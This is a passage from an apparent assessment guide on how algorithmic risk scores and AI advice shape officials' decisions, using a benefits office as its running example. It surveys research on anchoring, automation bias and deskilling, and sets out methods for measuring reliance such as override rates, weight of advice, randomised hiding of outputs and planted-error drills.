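In the benefits office, the assessor could sit beside an officer while she handles a few claims, including a flagged claim she approves, a flagged claim she refuses and one unflagged claim. The assessor notes the order of the screens, takes the times from the system's logs, and writes down what the officer already knew when the flag appeared. Reading the office manual can't replace this observation, because the manual may require officers to read the file first even though the day's list already shows the flag next to the claimant's name.

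| Step | In the benefits office | How the flag could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The claim arrives | The tool scores it overnight and puts it in a queue | Nobody may look closely at a low-ranked claim |
| The officer opens it | The risk score is at the top of the page | The score becomes her starting point |
| She reads the documents | The tool highlights two missing payslips | She studies the highlighted gap and skims the rest |
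| She weighs the claim | She sets the risk of fraud against the risk of making a family homeless | Fraud may count for more than it used to |
| She records her decision | Approving a flagged claim takes a written reason, and refusing it takes one click | Agreeing is quicker and safer |
| A supervisor signs | The supervisor sees the same score | The second check isn't independent |

Researchers have rarely been able to watch officials take these steps. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports, and the teams spent about 12 minutes on each. On average, they spent three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report,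 and just under three discussing it. Teams with access to the risk-scoring tool then opened a score from 1 to 20 and made their final decision.

Although the official process introduced the score only at the end, caseworkers sometimes made a game of guessing it beforehand, and they expected a long family history to raise it. An assessor should therefore ask officers what they expect the tool to show, because they can be thinking about its output before they see it.

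### Which claims a person opens

Suppose 200 claims arrive in a day, ten of them are fraudulent, and officers have time to examine 30 properly. If the 30 claims the tool scores highest include six of the fraudulent ones, even officers who make no mistakes will find only six. They can clear the 24 honest claimants, but they can't catch the four fraudulent claims the tool missed because they never examine those files.

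When a ranking decides which claims officers read, their review can correct false alarms but not omissions. The tool also looks better than it is, because all the fraud the agency finds will come from high-scoring claims. Both effects result from which claims get read, so they would occur even if officers had no automation bias.

The assessor should record on the map what happens to the cases at the bottom of each queue. In a benefits office, low-ranked claims may get quick approval, which does claimants no harm, whereas a low-ranked job applicant is rejected.

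### The number seen first

Anchoring, the pull of an early suggestion on a later estimate, is stronger when people see the suggested number before the facts. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment that scored estimates on a scale where 0 is the anchor and 1 is the true value. People who saw the anchor before the background information averaged 0.51, and people who saw it afterwards averaged 0.68. With an anchor of 20 and a true value of 120, those averages would correspond to estimates of 71 and 88.

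This suggests that showing the benefits officer the score after the file would weaken the score's anchoring effect but not remove it, although the study did not test AI advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested AI advice on a medical task in which participants judged tissue samples alone and with an AI system's estimate. On average, they moved about halfway from their own figure to the system's. That is a large shift for people who had already made up their minds, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. The average of two imperfect estimates is often more accurate than either one, so an assessor also needs to know how good the advice was.

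Language models can provide a starting point in words. If a model summarises a claim as "inconsistent income, documents missing", the officer may read the file as an explanation of that summary. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites earlier research in which people followed AI advice that conflicted with their own assessment and with expert advice, even against their own interests. A summary is harder to check than a score because the officer has to read the file to learn what the summary omits, and the summary is usually meant to save her that reading.

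### Where the officer looks

A flag draws attention to one part of a case and leaves less for the rest. Some of the best evidence comes from eye-tracking studies in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment in which people watched recordings of colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance when an AI system marked suspicious growths on the video.

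Less eye movement could just mean a more efficient search. A mammography experiment is more worrying because it measured what physicians found. They detected significantly less when they expected AI support, according to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Expecting help may be enough to make people search less carefully.

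In the benefits office, the tool might highlight missing payslips but not the employer's letter explaining why they are missing. The system's logs may show which documents the officer opened and for how long. If she opens the employer's letter in most unflagged claims but rarely in flagged ones, the flag has probably changed how she reads claims.

Officers may also ignore an output for reasons its designers didn't intend. The Colorado caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found middle scores useless. One called a 12 out of 20 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score had later gone into care, but the teams never discussed those percentages.

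### What the officer weighs

A tool can also change how much evidence people want before they act. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a web experiment with 290 people that compared a design that gave recommendations with one built around hypotheses for people to examine. Both groups performed equally well, but those who got recommendations needed less evidence to reach a conclusion and made a different pattern of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

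This matters even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are fraudulent. Without the tool, a cautious officer refuses ten fraudulent claims and five honest ones. With it, she refuses 15 fraudulent claims and ten honest ones. She gets 85 claims right either way. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would see no change, but five more honest families would lose their housing support.

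*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) studies how risk scores can change a decision-maker's priorities. Judges deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial must weigh the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date against the defendant's liberty. Officials awarding home improvement loans must weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes. Governments often assume that a risk score improves the estimate of risk without changing how the judge or official weighs that risk against other goals.

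To test this assumption, Green and Chen had to separate what people believed about risk from how much they cared about it. They recruited 2,140 people online, assigned them to the court or the loans setting, and showed some of them the risk score, a percentage with no recommended decision attached. In each setting, about a quarter of the participants estimated risks, and the rest decided whether to detain defendants or reject applicants. Green and Chen could then compare how people with and without the score treated cases that seemed equally risky.

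In the loans setting, the score lowered the average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. If people had gone on weighing risk as before, the rejection rate would have fallen from about 22% to 15%, according to Green and Chen's simulation. Instead, it was about 23%. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% without the score to 18.8% with it. The score led people to see applicants as less risky, but it also made them less willing to accept a given level of risk.

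The court results were more mixed. People who saw the score detained fewer defendants overall but reacted more strongly to differences in risk. They became less likely to detain someone with a perceived risk of 30% and more likely to detain someone with a perceived risk of 60%. Green and Chen estimate that this stronger reaction to risk widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points.

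Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Compared with those who didn't see the score, those who saw it gave risk more weight in their decisions, but said afterwards that it should matter less. A legislature might have good reasons to want officials to be more cautious about risk, but here nobody had chosen that policy.

The participants were laypeople whose decisions affected no real defendant or borrower. Different participants estimated the risks and made the decisions, because asking one person to do both would have drawn attention to risk even without a score. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a purely informative score can change people's priorities, though only weak evidence of how much it would change a judge's. In the benefits office, an assessor can compare refusal letters and case notes from before and after the tool was introduced. If officers used to mention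 children, illness or the danger of eviction and now mainly mention income discrepancies, that change deserves an explanation.

### The price of disagreeing

An officer who recognizes that a flag is wrong still has to override it. If approving a flagged claim requires a justification that takes six minutes to write, ten approvals take an hour, while each refusal takes one click. That difference can lead officers to refuse claims even if they don't trust the tool. The 2026 safety report includes an experiment on correcting wrong suggestions that fits this explanation.

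Even when overriding a score requires no paperwork, the risk of blame can make it harder to override a high score than a low one. An officer who overrides a high score and is wrong leaves a record that she ignored a warning. If she overrides a low score and investigates a blameless family, few people will ask why. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the caseworkers' decision. In both, the team had planned to take no further action, but decided after seeing a high score that someone should look into the case. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score".

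People can still resist such pressure. Chouldechova and co-authors (2022) studied a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault had caused the tool to show the wrong risk score for some families. Staff decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) points out that they did this even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had information from the call that the faulty score didn't reflect. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. So a right to override is more useful to people who have an independent way to spot errors.

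Time pressure makes every kind of checking harder. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, when participants had no time limit, a one-point difference in the AI system's estimate was associated with a 0.41-point difference in their final answer. Under time pressure, this rose to 0.48, while the weight of their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The shift was modest, and participants still gave their own estimate slightly more weight than the system's.

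The effect could be larger in an office, where the pressure lasts for months. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make accepting outputs a rational habit. An officer who handles forty claims in a four-hour morning has six minutes for each, half the time the Colorado teams had. The assessor should write the actual minutes next to each step on the map, then time a proper check of a flag. If a proper check takes ten minutes, officers can't be doing one for every claim.

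### Advice that fits what people already think

Not every experiment finds that people defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. In their first study, as described in an earlier version (Alon-Barkat 2021), participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from an expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a second study gave the same result.

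This is good evidence against the idea that people are generally in awe of computers. It is weaker evidence against over-reliance, because the experiment compared the computer with a human adviser and would show no difference if people gave too much weight to both. A benefits officer who follows wrong flags is over-relying on them even if she would have followed a colleague's wrong advice just as readily.

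The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. This finding undermines a common argument for such tools, that a neutral score will restrain a prejudiced official, because the official can accept the score when it suits the prejudice and find reasons to doubt it otherwise.

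Their third study, with public officials, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they didn't vary how aware people were of the scandal, so the officials may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

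Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's study of a Kentucky reform that gave judges a recommended default based on a risk score. Judges more often replaced the default with harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) surveyed 35 systematic reviews in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* and found a similar tendency among some officials, which they named the "just like I thought" phenomenon.

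The Colorado transcripts suggest that the prior belief needn't be a stereotype. Caseworkers accepted scores that matched the team's view, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question one. When a score didn't match, caseworkers discussed the tool's weaknesses, such as that it depended on old records and didn't use the new report. These criticisms were often reasonable, but they applied equally to the scores caseworkers accepted.

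An average override rate can hide selective adherence. Officers who override 20% of flags overall may override 30% for one group of claimants and 10% for another. Interviews may not reveal this, because Zerilli and colleagues found that officials sometimes use an algorithm they distrust, and that some don't use one they trust.

### Experts who hardly move

The most direct field test so far found almost no effect on decisions. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective US university during its 2022 admissions round, when admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy and chose at random which model's score the officers saw. The two models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, so chance determined whether many applicants got the higher or lower score.

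When officers saw the higher score, an applicant's chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not advance or reject anyone on the score alone.

The result is less reassuring than it first appears. Only about 4% of the applicants the models disagreed about got in, so a true effect of one percentage point, which is within the study's margin of error, would increase an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Most of the disagreements were only one or two points on the ten-point scale. Since officers saw a score for every application, the experiment can't show whether having scores at all changed what they looked for, which is the effect Green and Chen found.

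Studies of how risk scores affect judges' decisions have found different results. According to Lee and colleagues, a randomised trial by Imai and others found that giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the judges also made allowances for young defendants, and used the scores less over time.

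Professionals probably resist scores better when they have a lot of information about the case that the tool lacks. Green and Chen's participants had only seven facts about each person, so a score was a large part of what they knew, whereas the admissions officers had a whole application. If so, a benefits officer with a thin file and six minutes is closer to the laypeople in the experiment than to the admissions officers, whatever her training. The map should therefore record what other information she has when the output appears.

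### Skill over months

The colonoscopy figure in the 2026 safety report comes from Budzyń and colleagues, who studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres began using AI to detect polyps, which are growths in the bowel. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

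Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. This drop of six percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the study was observational, and the software wasn't the only thing that had changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection lasted. Zhou adds that it isn't clear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

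Lost skill is also a less certain explanation because, in the study's later period, even doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse. A change in patients or workload could equally have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

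Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have stopped searching as hard rather than lost skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Reduced effort would also fit the eye-tracking and mammography experiments. This matters to employers because a habit of attention may be easier to restore than a skill.

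A newer trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
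|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before.

This trial is better designed for the question because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors through all three periods. It still doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. *Augmentation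 or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. The present evidence is reason to check for loss of skill, but not enough to assume it.

People can also lose the habit of checking a tool's output while they are still using it. Spatola reports research in which people grew more reliant over time on systems that gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A short trial before launch could miss this, because the officers would still be checking.

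An assessor who arrives two years after launch usually can't find out how well officers worked without the tool. The agency should therefore have officers decide a set of past claims unaided before launch, and keep the results. It should also record their caseload and the mix of claims at the time, to help it judge whether changes in either explain a later fall in performance, which was uncertain in the Polish study.

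## Measuring reliance on the tool

A decision map shows where a tool's output could change what an officer does. An assessor also needs to know how often the output changes the officer's decisions, and whether those changes are for the better. Measures of reliance differ mainly in the data the assessor must collect. The weakest require only the agency's logs. Stronger ones also require the correct answer to each case and the answer the officer gave before seeing the tool's.

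### What logs and surveys can show

If an agency records both the tool's output and the final decision, it can calculate the override rate (the share of cases in which the two differ) without collecting more data. The agreement rate is the share in which they match, so it gives the same information.

Neither rate distinguishes officers who defer to the tool from officers who would have reached the same answer alone. An agency can partly separate the two by having the tool score every claim before launch without showing anyone the scores. If officers agree with the hidden scores on 90% of claims, an agreement rate of 95% after launch suggests a net shift of about five claims in a hundred. If they already agree on 95% before launch, the tool may have changed very little.

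Asking staff how much they trust the tool is a poor way to measure reliance, since people sometimes follow tools they distrust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. It makes the same criticism of the switch rate, or how often people change their answer after seeing the tool's. A high switch rate is good only if the tool was right.

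### How far an estimate moves

When the output is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For example, an officer estimates a self-employed claimant's monthly income at €1,200. The tool then estimates €1,600, and she settles on €1,300. She has moved €100 out of a possible €400, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its figure.

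It is generally reasonable for people to move about halfway from their own estimate towards advice (a weight of about 0.5) if the advice is well intentioned and independent of that estimate, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions*. People usually move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice from advisers described as low in quality, 37% for those described neutrally and 48% for those described as high in quality. People may therefore give more weight to a tool's advice if managers praise the tool, whether or not the advice is good.

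The measure doesn't reflect the quality of the advice. A weight of 0.25 is too high if the tool has confused two claimants, and too low if it has the correct tax records. The formula is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give results below 0 or above 1. Researchers often trim out-of-range results to fit, which can hide how strong the anchoring effect was.

Averages can also mislead, because 0.5 could come from ten officers who each move halfway towards the tool's advice, or from five who ignore it and five who copy it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised. An assessor should look at the spread of each officer's weights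 before quoting an average.

### Right and wrong changes of mind

For yes-or-no decisions there is a better measure, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call appropriateness of reliance. The officer first decides alone, then sees the output, then decides again. The assessor takes the cases in which her first answer differed from the tool's and calculates two shares:

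- **Relative AI reliance:** when the tool was right and she was wrong, how often she switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** when the tool was wrong and she was right, how often she held firm.

An example with two invented benefits offices shows why both shares are needed. Each office handles 1,000 claims with the same tool. In 800 claims, the tool agrees with the officer's first answer, the officer keeps that answer, and it is right 780 times. In the other 200, the tool and the officer disagree. The tool is right in 120 of these, and the officer's first answer is right in 80.

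Officers in Office A switch to the tool's answer in 96 of the 120 claims where the tool is right, and in 56 of the 80 where it is wrong. Officers in Office B switch in all 120 of the first group and in 32 of the 80 in the second. In each office, officers therefore switch 152 times and keep their own answer 48 times.

| Measure | What the assessor needs | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Logs | 4.8% | 4.8% |
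| Wrong outputs followed | Logs and correct answers | 76 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Switched when the tool was right and the officer wrong | First answers as well | 80% | 100% |
| Held firm when the tool was wrong and the officer right | First answers as well | 30% | 60% |
| Correct judgements given up | First answers as well | 56 | 32 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | First answers as well | 40 | 88 |

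Office A's officers would have made 860 correct decisions alone and made 900 with the tool, so the agency can truthfully report that the tool improved accuracy. But copying every output would also have produced 900 correct decisions. Only half of the officers' 48 overrides were correct, so human review added nothing to accuracy. In 56 claims, officers changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the output.

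In a hypothetical Office C, officers switch in 40 of the 120 claims and in none of the 80. Office C also gains 40 correct decisions, with an override rate of 16%, and its officers give up no correct judgements. Offices A and C are equally accurate, but the tool interferes far more with judgement in Office A. Office C still falls short of the ideal, because its officers keep 80 wrong answers that the tool could have corrected. Office B makes 48 more correct decisions than Office C, but its officers give up 32 correct judgements. An agency has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and it can't do so if the assessor reports only accuracy.

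The cause of the lost accuracy also matters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two losses, one from following a tool too often or too rarely and one from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. In a simplified version, officers who always knew which answer was right would switch exactly 120 times and gain 120 correct decisions. Anyone who switches 152 times can gain at most 88. Office B gained 88, so its whole shortfall comes from switching too often. Office A lost another 48 by switching in the wrong cases. Telling its officers to override the tool more might not help, since half of their overrides are already mistakes. They need some way to tell when the tool is likely to be wrong. The framework itself uses a lower benchmark, a rational person facing the same task, because no real officer knows all the answers.

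### What happened when researchers used the two shares

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the AI system was wrong on half of them. People's main failing was to ignore good advice. They switched to correct advice in only 30% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, but rejected wrong advice in 72% of the cases where their first answer was right.

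For a second group, the system also highlighted the words behind its prediction. This group switched to correct advice 39% of the time, a borderline statistically significant difference from the first group, and resisted incorrect advice about as often. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

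These percentages don't give an agency a normal range to aim for. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI system. A benefits officer with ten years' experience may behave quite differently from someone paid a few euros to judge hotel reviews.

Asking for a first answer changes how people work, because once they have given one they may defend it. If officers normally see the flag before the file, the test may therefore understate how much they rely on it. *Stuck on Suggestions* partly addressed this by leaving two weeks between the unaided and aided judgements of its 28 pathology experts, so that they were less likely to remember their first answers. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, so a test with such a gap should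 include a group that answers twice without the tool.

Such percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Office A's 56 lost judgements are 5.6% of all its claims, but 70% of the claims where a judgement could be lost.

The two shares also leave out every case where the tool agreed with the officer's first answer. In each invented office, the officer and the tool made the same mistake on 20 claims. An officer who had doubts about one of these claims might have checked again if the tool hadn't confirmed her view. The older measure in the table, wrong outputs followed, does count these claims, but it also counts mistakes she would have made anyway. An agency with no record of first answers can still use this measure.

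### Whether the pair beats the tool alone

Office A did no better than its tool, while Office B did better than either its officers or its tool alone. Research suggests that Office B's result is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly on AI systems that predict or classify. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g).

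Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

These averages are weak evidence of interference. A pair can do worse than the better partner alone because the person accepts bad advice or because she rejects good advice. In the 2024 review, pairs did worse than the better partner when that was the AI system, and better when it was the person. People rejecting good advice would explain this pattern at least as well as people accepting bad advice.

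The 2026 figures also have limits. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any one office. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI system alone. Without this test, an agency can't learn whether its officers' judgement adds anything to the tool, even if it finds that they do better with it.

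### Showing the output at random

Laboratory tests can't establish how officials behave when real people depend on the result. The best way to find out is to compute the tool's output for every case but show it to the decision-maker in only some of them, chosen at random. On average, the two groups of cases are alike, so a difference in decisions must come from seeing the output.

Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. It estimates whether someone who has been arrested will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A formula turns the score into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases and made the decision in all of them.

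*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% figure alone would overstate how often the judge deferred to it.

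The recommendation didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Following it automatically would probably have made decisions worse, because it was harsher than the judge and would have led to more unnecessary bail. The judge's independence was therefore useful in this case, whereas in many experiments the AI system does better alone.

Measuring accuracy in such a trial is difficult because nobody can observe whether a person held on bail would have offended if released. Benefits offices have a similar problem with claims they refuse. Random assignment helps. In an invented example, two groups of 500 defendants each contain the same unknown number, X, who would offend if released.

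- Without the score, the judge releases 350 people, and 50 of them offend. Of the 150 on bail, X − 50 would have offended, which leaves 200 − X on bail unnecessarily.
- With the score, the judge releases 370 people, and 52 of them offend. Of the 130 on bail, X − 52 would have offended, which leaves 182 − X on bail unnecessarily.

Using the score led to 18 fewer people facing unnecessary bail and two more offences, whatever X is. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour.

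A small average effect can also hide differences between groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. Both analyses used interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues had only about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the final results could differ. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a separate randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information the judges had, including the written statements used to justify arrests. That should make it easier to tell whether a judge ignored the score or knew something it didn't take into account.

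The unit of randomisation matters when the same people can appear in a trial more than once. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial in child protection that assigned whole households, so a family whose score was hidden at first stayed in that group for the rest of the trial. An earlier trial had assigned teams by the day, so families with repeated reports became more likely to have a score shown at some point. A benefits agency should also assign households, because an officer who saw a claimant's flag last month could remember it when handling a new claim with the flag hidden.

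### Planting known errors

Wrong outputs may be too rare, or too hard to recognise afterwards, for an agency to learn much from ordinary cases. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes discreetly adding mistakes to the assistance people receive and checking whether they notice. An organisation could then decide, for example, whether its staff need more training.

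A benefits agency could test how much its officers rely on a fraud-detection tool by giving them closed claims whose correct outcomes it knows. It would flag some honest claims as fraudulent and give some fraudulent ones low risk scores, because officers may catch one kind of error and miss the other. The errors should resemble those the tool makes, since catching an obvious one, such as a claimant flagged for being 200 years old, shows only that officers are paying minimal attention.

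The result is much easier to interpret if other officers get the same files with no flag. Suppose 80% of the officers who see no flag approve an honest claim, compared with only 50% of those who see the false flag. The flag has then changed the decision of about three officers in ten. Without the comparison group, the agency might blame the tool for all the wrong refusals, including those caused by a confusing file. This design also avoids asking anyone for two answers to the same case.

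Small drills give imprecise results. If officers catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could easily be from about 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%.

### Measuring again as people get used to the tool

Trials and drills can mislead if an agency runs them only once, because people change as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with this. They propose separating four effects, illustrated here with invented accuracy rates for officers in the twelfth month of a trial.

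| Officers | Accuracy in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 84% |
| Get it for the first time this month | 90% |
| Have had it all year | 87% |
| Had it for 11 months and lost it this month | 80% |

The immediate effect is a gain of six points, the difference between first-time users and officers who never had the tool. The habituation effect is a loss of three points, the difference between long-term and first-time users. These add up to the global effect, a gain of three points from using the tool all year. The skilling effect is a loss of four points, the difference between officers who have lost the tool and those who never had it.

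An ordinary trial would show only the three-point gain, so the agency would miss both the fading benefit and the loss of unaided skill. Even if it detected the fading, it would have to interview officers to find out why, because they might have stopped checking the tool's output or started ignoring it.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Some officers always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it at staggered times, and the rest begin with it and lose it at staggered times. The Polish colonoscopy study had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout.

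Choosing at random which cases show the output, as in Wisconsin, can't measure these effects without further assumptions. It can also misestimate the overall effect. Suppose constant use would eventually make officers 20 points more likely to agree with the tool, whether it is right or wrong. If they see the output in only half their cases, suppose the habit grows half as strong, so agreement rises by ten points. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 points of accuracy, so the trial would understate the eventual gain in accuracy by eight points.

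In Wang and Baiocchi's model, the long-run shortfall is (1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b, where p is the share of cases in which people see the output, a is the tool's accuracy and b is the eventual rise in agreement. If officers tire of false alarms and start ignoring the tool, the error reverses and the trial overstates how useful the tool will be. Wang and Baiocchi report that the first analysis of the Wisconsin trial found no carry-over between cases, but that its authors accepted their test may have been too weak to detect it.

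The double wedge needs many more people. A 12-month version has 24 different schedules, so it needs at least 24 officers to put one on each. In simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when agreement eventually rose by 20 points, and about 3,700 when it rose by five.

An office with 30 officers can't run such a trial on its own. It could have a few officers start using the tool later than the rest, and give everyone the same kind of drill at launch and every six months, in which officers review some files without the tool. The results would be less certain, because other things change over six months, but the office would get some warning if officers were catching fewer errors.

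### Costs and limits in live cases

The main ethical problem is that the subject bears the risk of a test that may benefit only the agency and later claimants. How serious this is depends on the test's design.

| Design | Main cost | Limit in live cases |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool silently | A delay before launch | Low risk to claimants, though the tool still processes their data |
| Own answer first, then the output | Extra time on every case | Unsuitable where a few minutes' delay could cause harm |
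| Showing or hiding the output at random | Many cases, and no help from the tool in some of them | Hard to justify if good evidence already shows that the output prevents serious harm |
| Planted errors | Realistic files and some loss of staff trust | A false flag must never decide a real claim |
| Staggered starts and withdrawals | Many staff over many months | Officers who lose the tool may need a second reviewer |

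Random hiding is often difficult because it requires many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 75%, an agency needs about 1,250 cases in each group. A national benefits agency could collect those in a few days, but a small town might need years.

Hiding the output is easiest to defend before an agency knows whether the tool helps, since neither group of claimants is then clearly worse off. A staggered launch is a good time to do it because some offices would have to wait for the tool anyway. Hiding a sepsis alert that has already saved lives is harder to defend. The hospital could instead compare two ways of presenting the alert, though it would learn less about what doctors do without it. In either case, someone outside the project should be able to stop the trial if one group starts to do much worse.

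Claimants can rarely give meaningful consent to such a trial, since a family that needs housing support can't realistically refuse. An agency should therefore get independent ethical and legal review, announce the trial publicly and give everyone in it the normal right to appeal. While the trial is running, the agency doesn't have to reveal which group a claimant is in.

Planting errors in live cases is harder to defend because a false flag could lead to an honest family losing its home. Even if the agency corrects the error quickly, the suspicion might stay on file. Closed or invented cases are much safer, though officers may recognise them and take more care than usual. If an agency uses live cases, someone who knows about the false flag must check each decision before it takes effect, and the agency must then delete the flag.

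Staff also have an interest in how reliance is measured. In the child protection trial, workers knew that the score would be missing for some families at random. An agency can tell officers that drills will happen without saying when. It should also promise not to discipline anyone over the results, because officers who fear for their jobs may override outputs just to look independent, which would make the override rate even harder to interpret.

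## Assessing recommender systems and chat assistants

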